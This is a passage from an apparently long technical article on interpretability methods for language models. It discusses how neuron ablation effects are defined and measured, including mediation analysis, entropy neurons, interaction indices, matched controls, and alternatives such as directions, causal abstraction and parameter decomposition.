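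One exception was the task of choosing between names like John and Mary, where ablating the selected neurons left accuracy unchanged. Earlier research traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small mainly to attention heads, so there may be few important MLP neurons to find. A ranking has a top 10% even if none of its neurons matter, so a high rank needs a causal check.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, from October 2026, reports much closer agreement between RelP and integrated gradients. They shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B, an overlap of 79% when counted in the same way as the 16%. Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. The syntactic study used one narrow task and compared only the very top of the ranking, while the top 10% of neurons in the other study includes many whose scores are too close to order reliably. In the syntactic study,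 integrated gradients took two minutes for each token position, compared with 40 seconds for RelP.

Two gradient scores could agree because they share errors, so the syntactic study used RelP only to propose neurons, then tested their causal effect on new sentences. It measured the model's preference for the right verb as a difference in log probability. It then replaced the proposed circuit's activations with their means, which should remove the preference if the circuit is necessary. It also replaced them with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, which should reverse the preference if the circuit is sufficient.

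| Intervention on Pythia-1B | Preference for the right verb |
|---|---|
| None | +3.48 |
| Means in 18 neurons and one attention head | +0.76 |
| Opposite sentence's activations in the same parts | −2.29 |
| Opposite sentence in full | −3.48 |

The circuit was therefore 78% necessary and 83% sufficient by these measures. Including every MLP neuron in the same layers and token positions (except those of layer 0 at the subject) raised the figures only to 83% and 88%, with about 6,000 times as many neurons. The attention head alone scored 67% and 68%. It carries information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. Ablating it also cuts off the ten neurons that feed into it, so the difference between the head's figures and the circuit's doesn't measure what the 18 neurons contribute.

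A separate test without the head gives better evidence about the neurons. At the subject's position, the researchers looked for the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that were at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. At a checkpoint about an eighth of the way through training, an estimated 21 neurons met both thresholds. Of these, 20 were also in the corresponding set later in training, and 18 were in the final model's set. This overlap is more informative than the stable mean activations in the audit, because the neurons had also passed the causal test at each checkpoint.

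RelP's ranking wasn't enough to build the final circuit. The researchers added a few neurons they had found with a supervised method, bringing the candidates to 21, then removed three because the circuit worked about as well with them ablated. The remaining circuit was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. It failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", so even neurons that pass causal tests on new sentences may not account for the behaviour in a slightly different construction.

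## What would make a neuron's effect well defined?

The circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head that accounted for most of Pythia-1B's verb agreement failed when an adverb came just before the verb, even though the neurons and their weights were the same. A neuron's effect, such as "0.02 nats", therefore has no definite meaning until the researcher describes the experiment in which it was measured.

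In causal inference, an effect is the difference between two situations that are identical except for one intervention. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so medical researchers estimate effects by comparing groups. A researcher studying a network can run the same input with and without the intervention and measure the effect on that input directly, apart from rounding error. It is still difficult to state exactly what the two runs have in common.

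### Six choices

A general formula for the effect of neuron i is

effect = average over x in D of [ m(x; aᵢ = r, K = k, H held) − m(x; K = k, H held) ]

| Symbol | Choice | What the researcher has to state |
|---|---|---|
| i | Unit | What counts as the neuron, and at which token positions |
| r | Replacement | A constant, or a value from another input and how to pick that input |
| D | Inputs | Which texts, and how the researcher selected them |
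| m | Metric | Loss, logit difference or another score, and whether the average keeps the sign |
| K = k | Other neurons | Which other neurons the experiment also overwrites, and with what values |
| H | Downstream parts | Which later parts keep the values they had before aᵢ changed |

In ordinary ablation, K and H are both empty, so the other neurons are intact and every later part responds. These defaults are reasonable, but they are choices, and papers seldom list them. The table omits sample size and arithmetic precision because they affect how closely a researcher can estimate the effect but don't change its true value.

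### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis deals with the last choice. A drug may act on a patient directly, and it may also cause a headache that the patient treats with aspirin, which has its own effects. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies this to language models, with neurons as the mediators. The test changes a word in a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and compares the probabilities of a masculine and a feminine continuation.

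Let t be the original prompt, t′ the changed one, z the neuron's activation and y the output. Then

total effect = y(t′, z(t′)) − y(t, z(t))

direct effect = y(t′, z(t)) − y(t, z(t))

indirect effect = y(t, z(t′)) − y(t, z(t))

We measure the direct effect by changing the prompt while holding the neuron at its old value. For the indirect effect, we keep the prompt and change only the neuron, which is the same as counterfactual patching.

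The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose y is the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", and that y is −1 for the "nurse" prompt and 3 for the "man" prompt. Giving the "man" prompt the neuron's "nurse" activation lowers y to 2.5, and giving the "nurse" prompt the neuron's "man" activation raises y to −0.2. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is then 4, but the direct effect is 3.5 and the indirect effect is 0.8, which add up to 4.3. The sums differ because swapping the neuron's activation changes y by 0.8 in the "nurse" prompt but only 0.5 in the "man" prompt, where the rest of the network is in a different state.

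In medicine, separating these effects requires assuming that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Neural network researchers don't need this assumption because they set the mediator themselves, but they still have to choose the inputs. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement and found two distinct mechanisms, depending on sentence structure. Models relied on similar neurons for sentences with similar structure. Averaging over both structures would mix two different effects into one number.

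### Neurons that work through the final normalisation

The same formulas apply when the treatment is ablating a neuron and the mediator is something later in the network. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to explain a group of neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, called entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large outgoing weights, yet hardly raise any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so the neurons presumably do something useful.

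Stolfo and colleagues suspected that entropy neurons work through the final normalising step. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the matrix that turns it into logits maps about a dozen directions almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. They make the stream larger while adding almost nothing to the logits directly, so normalisation divides by a larger number, all the logits shrink and the model becomes less confident.

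To test this, they set each neuron to its mean and measured the absolute change in loss in two ways:

total effect = average of | loss(stream without i, new scale) − original loss |

direct effect = average of | loss(stream without i, original scale) − original loss |

Only the normalising step and the conversion to logits come after the last MLP layer, so no other component can respond to a change in one of that layer's neurons. On 25,600 tokens of web text, holding the normalisation scale fixed did not significantly change the effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases left only a small fraction.

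The measured effect of such a neuron depends heavily on the metric. Suppose removing it shrinks the stream to 80% of its size, so all differences between logits grow by a quarter. With two possible tokens, the loss falls by 0.048 when the correct token's logit is 2 higher than the other's, and rises by 0.452 when it is 2 lower. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the average change is only +0.002, but the average absolute change is 0.088. With the scale held fixed, both averages are zero.

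GPT-2 small has a neuron that slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating entropy neurons affected how evenly the model spread its probability but rarely changed its top answer, so the effect on accuracy would be small.

Stolfo and colleagues summarise the mediated part of a neuron's effect as 1 − direct effect / total effect. They avoided using the indirect effect itself because any neuron with large outgoing weights can change the scale a lot, even if it mainly works by promoting a particular token. Their ratio is useful for ranking neurons, but it isn't a true share because it can be negative. If a neuron's direct effect would raise the loss by 0.5 and rescaling lowers it by 0.3, the total effect is 0.2 and the ratio is −1.5.

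In Pythia-410M, they also tried a different mediator, the part of the logits that tracks how common each token is. When they held it fixed, the effects of five selected neurons on the loss shrank. A neuron can therefore have several direct effects, one for each part of the network a researcher might hold fixed.

### Models without the normalising step

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, permanently removed the mediator from GPT-2 by replacing the changing scale in each normalising step with a constant. They replaced one scale at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. On filtered text, the final loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size.

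Baroni and colleagues then set the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium to their means. This changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation. The effect was much smaller than in the original in a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. Extra training alone therefore weakened the neurons' effect, but only removing normalisation eliminated it. The model without normalisation was also more confident than the original and its probabilities were less accurate, as expected if the neurons had been holding its confidence down. The change was so large that they think other causes contributed.

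Their paper also shows that researchers use the term "direct effect" loosely. Stolfo and colleagues hold the final scale fixed when they measure it, while Baroni and colleagues subtract a component's output from the final stream and let the normalising step recompute the scale. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, the average gap between a fixed-scale estimate and the effect measured with a recomputed scale was 49% of that effect's average size. The gap was zero without normalisation.

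### Effects that depend on the other neurons

The choice of K matters whenever neurons interact. One way to avoid choosing is to average over every possible K, as the Shapley value does, but that gives one half to every neuron in networks A and B. The Shapley interaction index applies the same averaging to pairs. With v(S) as the output when only the neurons in S are present,

index(i, j) = average over S of [ v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S) ]

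where the average first picks a size for S at random and then a random set of that size. The index is −1 for network A and +1 for network B, so it does tell them apart. (The signs are the reverse of the interaction in loss, because v counts what neurons add and not what their removal costs.)

The index can also find redundancy that pairwise ablation misses. If any one of ten neurons is enough to produce an output of 1, removing any two changes nothing, so their interaction in the intact network is zero. But the pair's index is −1/9, because the average includes the case where the other eight are absent. If all ten neurons are needed, the index is +1/9.

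Computing the index exactly requires v for every subset, which takes about a million runs per input for 20 neurons. Random sampling needs fewer runs, but each sample takes four, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons. Many of the sampled sets would also leave the network too damaged for us to learn much about its normal behaviour.

Using one particular K takes far less compute, only two runs per input. For example, Shilov and colleagues tested subsets of the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an", and from their results we can calculate how much the neuron in layer 5 reduces the divergence from the original prediction in three contexts.

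| Vowel neurons also in place | Divergence without the layer-5 neuron | Divergence with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five others | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 at most |
| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.65 | 0.06 to 0.07 | about 0.6 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

All three effects are correct and reproducible. A single average would hide that the neuron matters a good deal in two of the contexts and hardly at all in the other.

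### Paired tests and matched controls

Claims of necessity and sufficiency also need a stated context, especially claims of sufficiency. If a layer contributes nothing to a prediction, keeping any one of its neurons and ablating the rest will preserve the prediction, so that neuron will look sufficient. Shilov and colleagues guard against this with three tests on the same prompt and the same layers. They zero the group, then everything except the group, then everything. In all three tests, they spare a few neurons that influence a large share of all prompts. The group passes if zeroing it and zeroing everything each change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and zeroing everything except the group changes it by at most 0.2.

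For the vowel neurons, the median divergences were 4.99, 0.053 and 3.15, so removing six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all of the 86,016 in those layers. This may be because the remaining neurons push the output towards other words once the six no longer outweigh them.

Comparing a group with random neurons is a weak control, because layers differ so much in importance. Shilov and colleagues built a stricter control by shuffling neurons between their discovered groups within each layer, which preserves each group's size and the layers it spans. In a comparison using up to 10,000 groups, at least one real group passed all three tests on 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for the shuffled groups. Matching the real groups' sizes and layers was therefore enough to reach close to a third of their success rate.

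A layer-matched control still can't show what information a neuron carries. Yavuz's twelve neurons passed such a control but showed no sign of carrying information about the capitals in the questions. A content-matched control uses a replacement value that disturbs the neuron in a similar way but keeps the suspected information unchanged. For a neuron thought to track grammatical number, the replacement could come from a sentence with a different noun of the same number. If that does as much damage as changing the number, the effect isn't specific to number.

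### Is the neuron the right unit?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues describe the usual objection to treating a single neuron as the unit of analysis in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). Because of superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, a neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, or a pattern may be spread across many neurons. In either case, a direction in the layer's output, meaning a weighted combination of its coordinates, could be a better unit.

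The two kinds of ablation remove different things. Setting neuron i to zero subtracts aᵢvᵢ from the layer's output, including whatever that neuron writes in unrelated directions. Removing a direction u of length 1 changes the output o to

o − (o · u)u

which subtracts from every neuron only the part it writes along u. If 100 neurons each contribute 0.01 along u, ablating one of them removes 1% of the signal and removing u eliminates all of it.

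In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) made this comparison in a language model with 125 million parameters. Some units in each MLP layer computed "A and B" or "A and not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction, and the increase was larger at function words. Oskin concludes that researchers must ablate directions in a redundant network, or they will systematically understate importance.

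The experiment shows that a feature can matter when no single carrier does, but the factor of 148 is hard to interpret. A random direction in 768 dimensions accounts on average for about 1/768 of the squared length of the layer's output, while a direction chosen because the layer uses it may account for much more. A fairer control would be a direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the chosen one. The model is also small, and its MLP layers are unusual.

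Measuring a direction instead of a neuron adds a decision, because someone has to find the direction first. Two larger programmes, causal abstraction and parameter decomposition, try to make that decision less arbitrary.

### What causal abstraction offers and assumes

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For verb agreement, the algorithm could have one variable, N, which is either singular or plural and determines the verb. The researcher proposes which part of the network stores N, which can be a neuron, a group of neurons or a direction. They copy that part's activations from a singular sentence into the network's run on a plural one. If the part stores N, the network should choose the singular verb, just as the algorithm would if someone changed N. The share of sentence pairs on which the network and the algorithm choose the same verb measures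 how well the hypothesis fits.

This gives the effect a meaning as well as a size, because the hypothesis predicts what each replacement should do. But the method tests only the algorithms that somebody proposes, and its result depends on how freely the researcher may search for the part that stores N. A sufficiently complicated mapping could compute N from the words itself, and the test would then reveal more about the mapping than about the network. Researchers therefore usually restrict the search, for example to a few directions.

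A learned search for directions can help identify neurons. Shilov and colleagues describe work on addition in Llama-3.1-8B in which Feucht and colleagues used such a search, then selected the neurons whose outgoing weights pointed along the directions it found. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers and also help with questions about months, weekdays and hours. Ranking neurons by a simple score, activation times gradient, put 17 of the 28 in the top 40 for numerical addition, and 14 of the 15 relevant neurons for weekdays.

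### What parameter decomposition offers and assumes

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are also such pieces, but in this method training chooses the directions, and there can be more pieces than neurons. A second network estimates how important each piece is on each input. Training favors using few pieces per input and requires that the unimportant ones can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output.

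That requirement addresses the choice of K. In ordinary ablation, a neuron counts as unimportant if removing it doesn't change the output while the others are intact. Under the requirement, a piece is unimportant only if the output stays the same whichever other unimportant pieces are missing. Two pieces that cancel each other can be removed together but not separately, so both count as important.

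Redundancy remains ambiguous. If the two neurons in network A were pieces, we could satisfy the requirement by calling either one important and the other unimportant, since the output stays at 1 as long as one of them is in place. Training favours short lists of important pieces, so it would tend to keep one neuron and drop the other, although they do the same thing.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces. On average, 205 of them were important at any one token position. Running the model on only the important pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training computation.

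To check robustness, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant removals. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so the guarantee fails against a long enough search. They consider complete robustness undesirable, because a search can exploit tiny interference from circuits that are practically inactive, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. The method also assumes that a network has distinct mechanisms and uses only some of them at a time, and that simple mechanisms read from and write to few directions.

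### The case for neurons

A neuron is already part of the model, so it doesn't have to be fitted as a learned feature does. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron in the same model intervene on the same thing, whereas two learned decompositions can differ in their training data, size and penalties. Learned features also reproduce a layer only approximately, which leaves an error term that belongs to no feature. Neurons also differ from arbitrary directions because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

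The evidence that neurons are too mixed to be useful units is also weaker than it once seemed. The main alternative to studying neurons is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small and as accurate as circuits of such features. They suggest that earlier comparisons favoured the features because they were compared with the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which have no special status, instead of with the neurons. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

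It is uncertain how far this extends. Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer using 128 neurons or fewer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Their search may have missed many groups, so the true percentages could be higher. The neuron is currently the most reproducible unit for an intervention, but whether it is also a meaningful unit has to be tested case by case. One way to test this is with a rotation control like the one Zhou and colleagues used on image classifiers.

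### A worked specification

One of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found consists of nine neurons in layers 0 to 6 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating all nine makes the model continue as though a plural noun were singular. To test whether one of these neurons marks plural subjects, a researcher could use pairs such as "The secretaries near the car", where the next word should be "have", and "The secretary near the car", where it should be "has".

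| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Unit | The neuron's activation before the down-projection, at the subject noun only |
| Replacement | Its activation on the partner sentence, which differs only in the subject's number |
| Inputs | 500 new pairs, half with a plural original, with "car" and "cars" equally common |
| Metric | D, the logit of the verb that fits the original subject minus the logit of the other verb, with its sign |
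| Other neurons | Intact, then again with the other eight set to their values on the partner sentence |
| Downstream parts | All respond, then again with one later attention head at a time held at its original output |

Let x′ be the partner of x. The neuron's share of the whole difference between the sentences is

share = average of [ D(x) − D(x; aᵢ = aᵢ(x′)) ] / average of [ D(x) − D(x′) ]

D(x′) should be negative because it uses the same order of verbs as D(x). If D is 3 on the original sentences and −3 on their partners, and replacing the neuron's activation lowers D on the originals to 2.4, the neuron's share is 0.6/6, or 10%.

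When the other eight neurons are replaced, both terms in the neuron's effect must include that replacement. Only attention can carry information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb, so the neuron has no effect if every later attention head is held fixed. Holding one head fixed at a time shows which heads carry the neuron's effect.

The design also includes three controls. The first takes the replacement activation from a sentence with a different subject of the same grammatical number, such as "The teachers near the car". The second changes 100 random neurons in the same layer and position, with each change scaled to alter the stream as much as the suspected neuron's does. The third replaces the suspected neuron's activation at "cars" with its value at "car", which changes the number of a noun that isn't the subject.

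| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Changing the subject's number lowers D, and none of the controls does | The neuron carries the subject's number, and the model uses it to choose the verb |
| A different noun of the same number lowers D as much | The effect isn't specific to number |
| The random neurons lower D as much | Any change of that size at that position would do |
| Changing "cars" to "car" also shifts the choice of verb | The neuron marks plural nouns, and other parts pick out the subject imperfectly |
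| Only setting the neuron to zero lowers D | The verb choice depends on a constant signal from the neuron |
| No effect at first, but a clear one with the other eight replaced | The neuron can carry the number, but the others normally make it unnecessary |
| A narrow interval around zero in both contexts | The neuron contributes little to agreement in these sentences, at least while neurons outside the group are intact |
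| The effect vanishes when one head is held fixed | That head passes the neuron's signal on to the verb |

If these nine neurons can substitute for one another as the vowel neurons can, the first run will probably show almost no effect, and the researcher will have to rely on the run with the other eight replaced. A positive result would apply only to this construction. Finlayson and colleagues found two mechanisms, so the researcher would need a separate set of pairs for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where a clause separates the subject from its verb.
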